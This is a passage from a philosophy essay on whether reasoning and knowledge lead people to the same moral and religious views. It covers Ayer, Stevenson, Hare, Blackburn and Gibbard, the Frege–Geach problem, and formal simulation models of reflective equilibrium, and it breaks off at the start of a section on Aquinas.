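3. So a moral judgement is not merely a belief. It must at least include something like a desire.

The second premise comes from Hume. The belief that there is beer in the fridge motivates a person to go to the kitchen only if she wants a beer.

Externalists reject the first premise and point to the amoralist. Michael Smith accepts only a weaker premise, that moral judgements motivate people who are rational. The conclusion then no longer follows, because an irrational person could make the judgement without being motivated, as one would expect if it were a belief. McDowell rejects the second premise. His kind person needs no separate desire, because seeing the lonely guest properly is enough to move her. A subjectivist can accept both premises but deny that the conclusion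 follows. If "this is wrong" means "I disapprove of this", it states a belief about the speaker, and people who know their own minds will hold that belief only when they do disapprove.

The argument depends on the strict version of its first premise. Many philosophers reject that version, so the argument will persuade few people not already inclined to accept its conclusion.

### Ayer and Stevenson on moral disputes

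The English philosopher A. J. Ayer reached non-cognitivism by a different argument. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or if observation could count for or against it. In the chapter on ethics and theology, reprinted online as Ayer's *Extract 9* (2017), he looks for a way a moral statement could pass this test. "Stealing is wrong" can't mean that most people disapprove of stealing, because a person can say without contradiction that most people are wrong about something. For the same reason, it can't mean that stealing reduces happiness. Appealing to intuition doesn't help either, because people's intuitions conflict and no observation could decide between them.

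Ayer concludes that a moral judgment is not a statement at all. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" tells the thief nothing more than "You stole that money". The speaker could have said the shorter sentence in a tone of horror instead. He is not reporting his own feelings either. Ayer thinks that moral words express disapproval in much the same way that a man's tone and gestures can express boredom while he talks about something else.

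Ayer treats religion similarly. No observation could test whether there is a God beyond the observable world, so he thinks "God exists" is neither true nor false. He adds that this does not support atheism, because the denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless, and that agnostics are wrong to think there is a question to be undecided about. So Ayer, unlike most believers and atheists, denies that there is a correct answer. Few philosophers now accept his test of meaning, partly because the test itself seems to be neither true by definition nor testable by observation. His conclusion about God depends entirely on that test, but his conclusion about morality is also supported by the argument from motivation, which does not use it.

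G. E. Moore objected that if moral statements reported the speaker's feelings, a man who calls thrift a virtue and a man who calls it a vice would not be disagreeing, since both reports could be accurate. Ayer admits that the two men do not contradict each other on his theory either, but he replies that nobody ever really argues about values. People argue about what someone intended, what his act led to and what the circumstances were, hoping that an opponent who accepts the facts will come to feel as they do. This usually works if the opponent had a similar upbringing. If it fails, they say that his moral sense is undeveloped and resort to abuse. Ayer challenges his readers to invent a moral argument that is not really about logic or fact.

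The American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that people disagree about values in a different way than they disagree about facts. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their desires cannot both be satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example in which John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway.

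Most moral disputes involve both disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Stevenson describes a union that wants higher wages and a company that opposes them. The two sides also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen, how badly the workers are suffering, and whether the company could pay more and still make a profit. Suppose an auditor they both trust finds that prices have risen sharply, the workers are struggling, and the company could afford the raise if it put off building a new factory. The company's negotiator may change her mind, or she may accept every finding and still prefer the factory. In that case the two sides no longer disagree in belief but still disagree in attitude, and Stevenson thinks the moral issue remains. But if both sides came to want the same settlement, the issue would be over even if they still disputed the figures.

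In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson rejected any account of "good" that would let scientific method alone verify what is good. He later concluded that some moral disputes may have no rational solution. Yale refused him tenure, apparently because of this conclusion, when the atrocities of the Second World War were still fresh in people's minds.

He also thought that people use moral words to change one another's attitudes. According to the encyclopedia article *Emotive Theory of Ethics*, he identified a statement's emotive meaning with its tendency to arouse feelings in hearers. This makes it hard to say why a good argument is better than effective propaganda. A sneer at Martin's religious childhood might change his attitude faster than a careful account of the woman's last weeks. Stevenson did distinguish giving reasons from other forms of persuasion, but he thought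 that a reason supports a moral judgement only by tending to change the hearer's attitude, which a sneer can also do.

### What knowledge can still change

Knowledge is still useful. People favour many things only as a means to an end, and they can be wrong about whether the means will work. A legislator may vote against euthanasia solely to protect frail patients from pressure by their families. If she learned that a strict legal procedure protected these patients better than a ban that some doctors secretly break, she would have to change her vote to serve her own aim. People can also favour something without knowing what it leads to. The company's negotiator might have wanted the factory less if she had known that some of her workers were skipping meals.

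Facts and logic together can expose inconsistency. Ayer says that if a man disapproves of every act of a certain kind, we can try to show him that a particular act is of that kind. Whether it is of that kind is a question of fact. Martin's view about ventilators was open to this kind of argument.

Stevenson claimed that his theory leaves more room for facts than its rivals do. If "good" meant "helps us survive", only facts about survival could bear on whether something was good. If the word expresses an attitude, any fact that might affect someone's attitude could matter. But a fact that affects Ruth's attitude may not affect Martin's, even if neither has overlooked anything.

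Human beings have similar fears and affections, so perhaps nearly everyone who knew enough would come to favour the same things. A non-cognitivist can accept this, but would say that these people had come to feel alike, not that they had found something out. If Street's imaginary people who evolved more like lions knew just as much, they might all favour something else.

### Hare and the fanatic

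The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare wanted to show that moral argument was more than a way of influencing people's feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that he shared the emotivists' view of facts but learnt from Kant that reason also governs commands. He thought the emotivists had confused what we do in saying something with what we bring about by saying it. If I tell you to shut the door, I have told you to shut it whether or not my words influence you.

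Hare holds that a moral judgement prescribes an action universally. Someone who says that you ought to keep your promise is telling you to keep it, and is committed to saying the same to anyone else in a situation like yours, including himself.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines that A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If B merely decides to have A locked up, we have no logical objection. But if he says that he *ought* to do it, he commits himself to a principle, perhaps that creditors should imprison debtors when there is no other way to get the money. By the same principle, C should imprison B. B does not want to go to prison, so he can't sincerely accept the principle and has to take back what he said about A. Hare thinks the argument has force even if B owes nothing, because B must still say what should happen to him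 if he were in A's position.

An intelligent person should be good at this kind of argument, since it requires knowledge of how the other person lives, some imagination, and consistency. But it also requires B not to want to go to prison. Hare admitted that it fails against someone he called a fanatic, who will sacrifice his own interests to an ideal. Suppose B believes that debtors deserve a hard time. He knows what the prison is like and applies his principle to everybody. When we remind him of his own debt, he says that C should lock him up too, and he means it. Hare's most disturbing example is a Nazi who discovers that he is of Jewish descent and, without overlooking any fact or being inconsistent, concludes that he and his family should die with the other Jews.

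Hare thought that real fanatics were rare, and most Nazis would surely have looked for an exception. But his definition also covers many people whom we would normally call principled. If Martin sincerely wants doctors to refuse him when he is dying in pain and begging for help, he puts an ideal above his own interests, which makes him a fanatic in Hare's sense.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to argue the fanatic out of his position. He says that when I imagine myself in someone else's place, I must give her preferences the weight I would give them if they were my own. A universal prescription applies to people in every position, so anyone who makes one must weigh all the preferences it affects by their strength. The fanatic's ideal then counts as one more preference, and the debtors' wish to stay out of prison will almost certainly outweigh it. This argument led Hare to a form of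 utilitarianism that aims to satisfy people's preferences rather than make them happy.

The encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* remarks that Hare "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic". The complaint seems fair, because B thinks debtors deserve to suffer, whatever he or anyone else wants. If he agreed to count this as a mere preference, he would already have given up the view that Hare was trying to argue him out of. Hare also allowed that anybody can avoid his conclusion by making no moral judgements, so even if the new argument worked, a clever and well-informed person could ignore it without making a mistake.

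### Blackburn and Gibbard on being mistaken

Simon Blackburn thinks that we project our sentiments onto the world. We disapprove of cruelty, and then speak as though wrongness belonged to cruel acts as loudness belongs to a noise. Unlike Ayer, he thinks we are entitled to speak this way, and he calls his attempt to justify it "quasi-realism". Van Roojen (2015), in *Expressivism*, describes most present-day expressivists as quasi-realists who have developed emotivism rather than abandoned it.

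Many quasi-realists rely on a modest account of truth, on which calling a sentence true is just affirming it. Someone who disapproves of cruelty can then say it is true that cruelty is wrong. She can even say that cruelty would still be wrong if everybody approved of it, which expresses her disapproval of cruelty in all circumstances, including when people have come to like it. A quasi-realist can therefore agree with the realist that there is a correct answer about euthanasia. But realists hope to explain our moral thinking by the moral facts, whereas quasi-realists explain our talk of moral facts by our attitudes.

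Allan Gibbard proposed in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that moral judgements express the acceptance of norms. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he replaced norms with plans. Ruth's judgement is something like a plan to help the woman die if she is in exactly that doctor's position, and Martin's is a plan to refuse. Neither of them is a doctor, but people can plan for situations they will never face. Some philosophers doubt that we really make plans for being other people.

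Plans may help with a difficulty expressivists have faced since Ayer. Bex-Priestley and Shemmer point out in *A Normative Theory of Disagreement* that if moral judgements resemble desires, it is puzzling that we so often think people with different moral judgements disagree. A farmer may want rain while his neighbour wants sunshine, and neither thinks the other is mistaken. On Gibbard's account, Ruth and Martin are at least answering the same question of what to do if one is the doctor.

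Blackburn treats whether someone's moral view is mistaken as itself a moral question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on his account, a person who says "Nobody with consistent moral views is mistaken" is making a very permissive moral judgement, that everyone should do whatever he believes is right, even though the sentence sounds like a neutral remark about morality. Anyone who condemns Hare's Nazi has to reject that judgement. Blackburn can also condemn Street's coherent Caligula and say it is true that Caligula is wrong.

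It is harder to see how someone could suspect that his own view is mistaken. In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn says he admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He has seen other people form bad opinions because they lacked these qualities, and it would be smug to think that he never lacks them himself. A person's moral views improve when they change because he has gained more of these qualities. Gibbard similarly thinks that we accept norms about when to trust our own judgements and other people's. Martin might distrust any conclusion he reached while he was exhausted or afraid, and so come to doubt a view he formed at his father's deathbed.

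This does give greater intelligence a direction. Information and coherence are both on Blackburn's list, and he can sincerely say that people who have more of them tend to get closer to the truth. But the list expresses his attitudes. A zealot might admire obedience, purity and an unbending will, and distrust imagination as a weakness. He and Blackburn will each say that the other has a terrible idea of improvement. If both became more intelligent, each might improve by his own standards and end up further from the other. A realist would have no better way of persuading the zealot, but he could say that one of them was right independently of the standards they started with.

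Andy Egan raised a related objection in 2007. Suppose one of my moral views would survive every change I count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, it seems I cannot make sense of that view being mistaken, although I can easily think a view of yours is mistaken even if it would survive every change you count as an improvement. I would then have to regard myself as safe from a kind of error that threatens everybody else. This result is odd, but it would reassure very few people, because nobody knows which of their views would survive.

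Expressivists also have trouble explaining doubts that fall short of a change of mind. A woman may be quite sure that eating meat is slightly wrong, or faintly suspect that it is very wrong. Michael Smith argued in 2002 that desires vary in too few ways to account for this. If their strength represents how wrong she thinks the act is, and their stability represents how well her view would withstand new information, no feature of desire is left to represent how sure she is. Expressivists have proposed several answers, and critics have objected to each. The problem matters here because people often become less certain of a moral view as they learn more, long before they give it up.

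### Whether moral reasoning is reasoning

Peter Geach published the best-known objection to non-cognitivism in 1965. He drew on the logician Gottlob Frege, and philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem. His example is an argument that anyone can follow:

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

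Suppose that "tormenting the cat is bad" simply expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. The words may do that in the second line of Geach's argument, but someone could accept the first line without objecting to tormenting cats at all. The words would therefore mean different things in the two lines, and Geach's argument, which is plainly valid, would be no better than "If he is at the bank, his feet are wet; he is at the bank, cashing a cheque; so his feet are wet."

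Blackburn answered in *Spreading the Word* (1984) that the first line expresses an attitude towards attitudes. A person who says it approves of linking two attitudes, so that anyone who disapproves of tormenting the cat also disapproves of getting a brother to do it. If she disapproves of the tormenting but not of recruiting her brother, she has what Blackburn calls a "fractured sensibility", which she cannot herself approve of. Critics replied that someone who accepts Geach's premises and rejects his conclusion has contradicted himself, whereas a person with a fractured sensibility has only failed by her own standards, like a smoker who disapproves of smoking.

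Gibbard's method does better. In a simplified version, treat "bad" as "to be avoided" and consider every complete plan a person might have about the cat. She could avoid both tormenting it and recruiting her brother, avoid only the tormenting, avoid only the recruiting, or avoid neither. The first line rules out avoiding only the tormenting, and the second rules out avoiding only the recruiting and avoiding neither. The only plan left is to avoid both, so anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion. "Tormenting the cat is bad" makes the same contribution in both lines because it picks out the same two plans in each. Someone who doesn't mind tormenting cats can accept the first line, which leaves three of the four plans open.

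It helps Gibbard that plans can conflict in much the same way as beliefs. A person who intends to be in both Paris and Rome at noon is inconsistent. Permission is harder for Gibbard to explain. Someone who thinks that tormenting the cat is not bad need not plan to torment it, so he has to explain why her state of mind conflicts with a plan to avoid tormenting it, rather than merely differing from it.

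Even if expressivists can explain which moral judgements fit together, they may not have explained moral reasoning. Cian Dorr argued in 2002 that they would have to approve of something like wishful thinking. Suppose a woman has a low opinion of George and believes that if hitting Sam is wrong, George will hit him. She then comes to think that hitting Sam is wrong, and concludes that George will do it. Her inference looks sensible, but if expressivists are right, only her attitude to hitting Sam has changed, and that seems a poor reason to predict what George will do.

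Some expressivists reply that a solution to Geach's problem would also solve this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Roojen doubts it, because we can use logic to find that certain judgements conflict without learning which of them to give up. With ordinary beliefs, we decide by looking at the evidence. Non-cognitivists need to explain what could guide that decision for attitudes.

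If non-cognitivists can't explain how people reason about morality, that is a reason to doubt non-cognitivism, not Geach's argument, which is as good as any in logic. If they can, an intelligent person's skill at inference will be as useful for finding conflicts in ethics as it is elsewhere. It will show Martin that he can't keep both his rule against hastening death and his view about the ventilator. But which he should give up will depend on what else he cares about, and if his other attitudes fit his view of the doctor as well as Ruth's fit hers, logic will give neither of them a reason to change their view of the doctor.

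## Reflective equilibrium and whether it leads people to the same conclusions

Many philosophers think that when two of a person's views conflict, the person should make whichever change leaves their views as a whole fitting together best. The aim is reflective equilibrium, which a person reaches when their judgements about cases, general principles and background beliefs fit together after they have revised them in the light of one another. Knight, in *Reflective Equilibrium*, describes this as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Both realists and non-cognitivists can use it, since it does not assume that there are moral facts.

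### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels on the method

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954), where he applied it to logic. He thought that rules of inference and particular inferences are justified by their agreement with each other. We change a rule if it would commit us to an inference we cannot accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

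John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and gave it its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not upset or frightened, and has nothing to gain from the answer. These may be general or about particular cases. She then looks for principles that explain these judgements and also apply to cases she has not yet thought about. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either.

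Rawls also let people discard judgements they make hesitantly. Knight doubts this is wise. A man with far-right convictions may feel only a faint attraction to equality, and if he discards it at the start, he loses what was most likely to change his mind.

Martin could apply the method to the ventilator case by replacing his rule against hastening death with the principle that nobody may *intend* a death. This would allow a doctor to switch off a ventilator if she intends only to stop a burdensome treatment. It would also allow her to give morphine for pain while expecting it to shorten the patient's life. If Martin accepts this too, he has more reason to trust the principle; otherwise, he has more revising to do.

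So far, Martin has only looked for principles that fit what he already thought. Rawls and Norman Daniels call the result a narrow equilibrium. To reach a wide one, Martin must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and theories about other matters, such as what a person is or how institutions behave. He might end up rejecting most of the judgements he started with.

Daniels requires the background theories to have some independent support. Suppose Martin defends his principle with the theory that medicine exists only to heal, and believes this theory only because he thinks doctors may not kill. The theory then adds nothing to his case. It would strengthen his case if he had reached it by studying why patients trust doctors.

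### What intelligence and knowledge contribute

An able person notices conflicts sooner, follows arguments further and thinks of principles that other people would miss. Knowledge of the facts matters too. Manuel Cordes, whose work is described in *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025), argues that we can compare a principle with a judgement about a case only if we have beliefs about the facts of the case. New facts can therefore upset an old principle. His example is the rule in British law against trying anybody twice for the same crime. Once DNA testing could show that someone had been wrongly acquitted, the rule clashed with what people felt should happen, and lawmakers gave it up.

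Reaching a wide reflective equilibrium requires more intelligence than anybody has. Rawls said a person should ideally consider every principle she could plausibly adopt, with all the relevant arguments, and he doubted that anyone could finish. A more intelligent person could get closer. But Knight points out that principles and theories affect the result only if the person comes to accept them. If she can't believe an elegant theory after thinking it over, she has to leave it out. The result therefore depends on what seems right to her, and an argument can seem right to only one of two people who understand it equally well.

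Rawls asked whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium but declined to speculate. David Lewis wrote in 1983 that philosophers can work together to find out which equilibria survive examination, but that each of us then has to settle on one.

### Whether starting points survive

Peter Singer objected in 1974 that Rawls had made the correctness of a moral theory depend on whose judgements we test it against. If two people reach different equilibria, each person's theory is correct when tested against that person's judgements. Singer also suspected that many of our considered judgements are left over from religions we no longer believe in, or from customs that once helped groups survive, and he saw no reason to build a theory to fit them.

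Richard Brandt, quoted by Brun and colleagues, thought reflective equilibrium seemed to be "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". He did not see why making beliefs coherent should make them credible if none of them was credible to begin with. Removing every inconsistency from a novel's plot, for example, does not make its events any more likely to have happened.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone one of whose considered judgements is that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He could follow the method perfectly and still believe this at the end, yet it is hard to accept that his belief would be justified. They suggest that people should start only from judgements they are already justified in holding. Knight reports that defenders of the method usually reject this restriction because the method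 is meant to work out which judgements are justified. That is a reason not to assume the answer at the start, but it does not solve the problem raised by the random killing example.

Defenders also reply that the method is less conservative than Brandt supposed. Michael DePaul argues that a person may undergo something like a conversion, perhaps after reading Marx or Nietzsche, and need not give her earlier judgements any priority over her later ones. Catherine Elgin gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, but she allows that good reasons can overturn it. So people need not keep their starting points, but it doesn't follow that those who abandon them will all move in the same direction.

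Daniels answered Brandt by comparing moral judgements with reports of what we see. We trust our eyes partly because we have a theory of how they work. We have no such theory for moral judgement, but Daniels thought it unfair to demand one before moral theory had developed further. Street would say that we now have the beginnings of such a theory, based on how natural selection influenced our values, and that it does not support moral realism. Daniels also hoped that wide equilibrium would make disagreements easier to handle, since people might trace them to background beliefs they could check.

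T. M. Scanlon argued in 2003 that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method. Anyone who proposes a different method can persuade us that it is a good one only by appealing to what seems right to us on reflection. Singer himself trusts the principle of universal benevolence because it seems self-evident when he thinks about it carefully. This is an effective answer to Singer, but even if reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method, people who use it may reach different conclusions.

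Folke Tersman tries to deal with disagreement before the process begins. According to Brun and colleagues, he argues that if Ruth knows that someone as well placed as she is rejects one of her judgements, she can't treat it as a considered judgement and shouldn't start from it. People would then start from shared premises and be less likely to reach very different conclusions. Tersman admits the drawback that fewer starting points leave more choices open. Ruth and Martin would both have to set aside their views about the doctor, and probably about the value of a life and the authority of a patient's wishes, so they would stop disagreeing about euthanasia only because neither would have an opinion on it.

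### The ideally coherent Caligula

Critics who say that coherence is not truth assume there is some further truth that a coherent set of values could match. Street denies that there is, because she thinks people's reasons depend on their own values, once they have corrected their factual mistakes and contradictions.

To see what this commits her to, Street considers the ideally coherent Caligula, a character Allan Gibbard invented in a discussion of Kantian ethics. Caligula's one aim is to make other people suffer. He knows every relevant fact, including exactly how his victims feel, because their suffering is why he tortures them. No part of him wants friends or would feel ashamed if he thought longer about what he does, and greater intelligence would make him more effective at torturing people.

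In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street asks us to imagine Caligula properly, to make it easier to believe that he has most reason to go on torturing people. Real people who enjoy cruelty nearly always care about other things, such as trust, company or their own safety, so a real torturer is probably making a mistake by his own standards. Someone with no such concerns would be more like an alien than a Roman emperor. Our values give us excellent reason to lock him up, but Street can't say that he has failed to notice something.

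Constructivists who follow Kant deny that he could be coherent. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues roughly as follows:

1. Caligula can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it, so he needs a reason to do so.
2. He treats his aims as worth pursuing because he has chosen them, so he must value his own capacity to choose.
3. His victims have the same capacity, so he must value it in them too.

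Like Gewirth's argument, this one has most trouble showing that the agent must grant other people the same standing he grants himself. Caligula might value his own power of choice and nobody else's. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are. On her view, when a victim begs Caligula to stop and he understands her, he has already begun to treat what she says as a reason. But he can understand her reason without sharing it, just as a bidder at an auction can know exactly why her rival wants a painting and still bid against him. Unless Kantians can show why Caligula must share the victim's reason, constructivists will have to accept that he may have no reason to stop.

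### A formal model

Few people start with values like Caligula's, so it matters how much reflection narrows more ordinary differences. Philosophers debated this for decades with only loose descriptions of reflective equilibrium. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) developed a version exact enough to run on a computer.

They represent a topic as a pool of sentences, along with the negation of each, and a list of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. These may conflict in ways she hasn't noticed, but they never include both a sentence and its negation. Her *theory* is a consistent set of principles from the same pool, and its content is everything that follows from them. A formula gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

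Z = αA·A + αS·S + αF·F

A (account) measures how closely the theory's content matches her commitments. S (systematicity) is higher when more follows from fewer principles. F (faithfulness) measures how far she has kept the commitments she started with. The three alphas are weights that add up to 1.

Each measure equals 1 minus the square of a fraction:

- For account, add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for every sentence it implies on which she has no view. Divide by the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.
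- For systematicity, subtract 1 from the number of principles and divide by the number of sentences in the theory's content.
- For faithfulness, count the initial commitments that she has dropped or reversed, and divide by the number of sentences in the pool.

She first picks the theory that gives the highest Z with her current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest Z with that theory. She repeats both steps until nothing changes, choosing at random if there is a tie. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination of theory and commitments has a higher Z and her commitments are exactly the content of her theory.

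### Four sentences about killing one to save five

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example taken from the literature on runaway trolleys:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man in front of the trolley to save the five.
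4. A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3 and the negation of sentence 2. Suppose a woman begins by accepting sentences 1, 2 and 3, as many people do. Freivogel sets the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The formulas that Beisbart and colleagues use then give these scores:

| Theory | Commitments | A | S | F | Z |
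|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.994 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| Sentence 4 | Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | 0.894 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.942 |
| Sentence 4 | Sentences 1, 3 and 4, and the negation of 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.994 |

She could turn her three judgements into three principles, but that isn't very systematic. Sentence 4 is a better theory, even though it contradicts one of her judgements. Her best move is to accept it and change her mind about the switch, which brings her into full equilibrium. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 2008 article supplied the example, made the same change herself. She once thought that the bystander was permitted to divert the trolley and later came to think that he was not.

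The result depends on the weights. Keeping all three judgements as principles and rejecting sentence 4 would give the woman a higher final score than the one in the table only if she gave faithfulness more than four times the weight of systematicity. That weighting would not break any rule in the model. Beisbart and colleagues similarly argue that Brandt's charge of conservatism is true only for some weights.

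The outcome also depends on which sentences are in the pool. Suppose somebody suggests a fifth sentence, that a person may redirect a threat already under way but must not create a new one. This implies all three of the woman's original judgements, so she can adopt it as her only principle, keep all three, and get the highest possible score of 1, whatever the weights. An intelligent person is more likely to think of such a principle, and so could keep a judgement that a less inventive person would give up.

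### What happened in the simulations

Freivogel used the model to find out how often different people would agree. He generated 13,000 random sets of arguments on pools of seven sentences and gave each set two random starting views, making 26,000 cases. The sentences were letters with no moral content.

In 13,621 of these cases, the process led to at least one full equilibrium, and in 10,440 it led to exactly one. In the other 3,181, nearly a quarter, the same starting view could lead to different equilibria because of ties. In 2,444 pairs, both starting views led to exactly one full equilibrium, and 648 of these pairs, or 27 per cent, reached the same one. This selection favours agreement, since Freivogel left out starting views that led to no full equilibrium or could have led to different ones.

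People can agree more without agreeing completely. Freivogel calls two views compatible if someone could hold both without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7 per cent were compatible at the start and 31 per cent at the end. Part of this rise came from people removing contradictions within their own views rather than moving closer to each other. A view that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other view, and nobody in full equilibrium holds such a view.

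Of the pairs who started with compatible views, 17 per cent ended with incompatible ones. This happened when only clumsy theories could cover everything the two people believed between them. Each person chose a simpler theory, and the two theories conflicted.

Freivogel also tried other weights. The last column of this table comes from a separate test, in which he took 30 sets of arguments and ran the process from every possible starting view, 2,186 for each set.

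| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Pairs with unique results that agree | Compatible at start | Compatible at end | Different equilibria per set (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% | 55 |

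People agreed most when they cared most about having a systematic theory, and least when they cared a great deal about keeping their original views. Freivogel suspects that the demand for systematic theories produces much of the agreement, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from. If so, the agreement is weak evidence of truth, since people who prefer simple theories will tend to agree about ethics whether or not the truth about ethics is simple. Physicists can defend their preference for simple theories by pointing to successful predictions, but moral philosophers have no comparable record.

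In this model, with Freivogel's usual weights, a median of 870 starting views per set reached full equilibrium, and they led to a median of only 22 different final views. Some critics' claim that reflective equilibrium allows almost as many final views as starting points is therefore clearly false in this model. However, in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and its negation was accepted in another.

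If a person starts with a single principle and accepts exactly what follows from it, her theory accounts for all her commitments, she has only one principle, and she has changed nothing. All three measures equal 1, so Z also equals 1, regardless of the weights or the size of the pool. Any sentence that the arguments do not rule out by itself, including the ideally coherent Caligula's one principle about suffering, can therefore be part of a full equilibrium for somebody.

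Freivogel does not think this is a serious problem. He reasons that people who discover that others have reached drastically different equilibria ought to become suspicious and re-examine their own, as Scanlon and Tersman recommend, but his simulated people never learn what anyone else thinks. This advice is reasonable for Ruth and Martin, but it would not help with Caligula, who has no reason to care that other people disagree with him unless their disagreement bears on something he already values.

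### Meeting cases one at a time

The people in Freivogel's simulations survey every sentence at once, which no real person does. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) models ten people who consider cases one after another. Each case has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle covers a central case and any case that differs from it by no more than a set amount, called the tolerance. The model has 128 possible equilibria, not counting the trivial ones in which a person accepts everything or nothing.

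For euthanasia, the five features might be whether the patient is dying, is in pain, has a clear mind, has asked to die, and has kept asking. Suppose Ruth's central case has all five, and she tolerates one difference. She then considers a patient who is neither dying nor in pain but has a clear mind and keeps asking to die. This case differs in two features, so her principle excludes it, but suppose her intuition is that the doctor may act. The model gives her four ways to handle the conflict:

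- She can ignore the intuition and follow the principle.
- She can put the case aside and come back to it later.
- She can change the central case, for example to a patient who is in pain but not dying.
- She can raise her tolerance to two differences.

Her principle still covers 6 of the 32 cases if she changes the central case, and 16 if she raises her tolerance. Two people who start with the same principle and the same intuition can therefore reach very different views after considering this one case, without either making a mistake.

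When the ten people started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They agreed less, even in the best case, than people who started with the same principle did in the worst case. But people who shared a starting principle also drifted apart, and they drifted further when they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each intuition could create another conflict and each conflict could be resolved in several ways.

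People who usually adjusted their tolerance ended up closer together than people who usually changed the central case, mainly because there are fewer tolerances to choose from. But if they began with a low tolerance and met a run of cases they wanted to reject, adjusting it could leave them with a principle that covered nothing.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter could reduce the number of equilibria by making the ten people alike in nearly everything, including their starting principle, habits for dealing with conflict, ranking of the features and order of cases. They also tried arranging the intuitions around one key feature, as if everyone had partly seen the same moral truth. This helped only when people had intuitions about at most about a tenth of the cases.

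Kelly and McGrath attributed disagreement to different starting points. These results suggest that people can also reach different conclusions because of the order in which they consider cases and how they resolve each conflict. More intelligence should reduce this kind of disagreement, since someone who could hold all the cases in mind at once would be less affected by which came first. But greater intelligence would not remove differences in starting values or in how much people care about simplicity.

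### Limits of the models and later work

Both models are far simpler than anybody's moral thinking. Freivogel notes that a realistic application could easily involve more than a hundred sentences, which would allow about 5 × 10^47 positions, too many for any computer to search. His simulations use random arguments, whereas people have shaped real moral arguments while trying to persuade each other. The simulated agents also all accept the same arguments and use the same weights, which probably makes agreement easier.

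The percentages mean little outside these set-ups. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that its behaviour depends heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences. They therefore could not draw general conclusions about how well any version performs.

The simulated people in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Real people do, and this might lead them to agree again. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made simplifications that help each simulated person reach an equilibrium, and they expect real people to be no better at agreeing, at least when they think alone. But they also assigned most intuitions at random, and human intuitions are not random. For example, nearly everyone who thinks about the dying woman feels sorry for her.

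Later work has mostly looked at what happens when people have something in common or talk to each other. According to Brun and colleagues, Richard Lohse simulated citizens who hold different moral doctrines and revise their views a little at a time. They were more likely to agree on a political conception of justice if more of their doctrines implied it. In the same way, Ruth and Martin might agree that patients may refuse treatment without sharing a theory of why this is right. Ruth values the patients' freedom, and Martin thinks forcing treatment on them is cruel.

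Baumgaertner and Lassiter have since built a model in which people tell each other how they have classified cases and treat these reports as precedents. The more connections there were between people, the more likely they were to arrive at the same principle. A precedent has this effect because other people know about it, and would have the same effect even if the person who set it was wrong.

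## How far unaided reason reaches in religion

A believer and an atheist may both be in reflective equilibrium, but only one can be right about whether God exists. Natural theologians think people can use reason to find out which one is right.

### Aquinas and the First Vatican Council

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century friar whose work became central to Catholic theology, thought reason could prove some truths about God but not others. He says in *Summa Contra Gentiles* that philosophers have proved that God exists and that there is only one God. In his view, they could never have worked out that God is also three persons, and Christians know this only because God revealed it.

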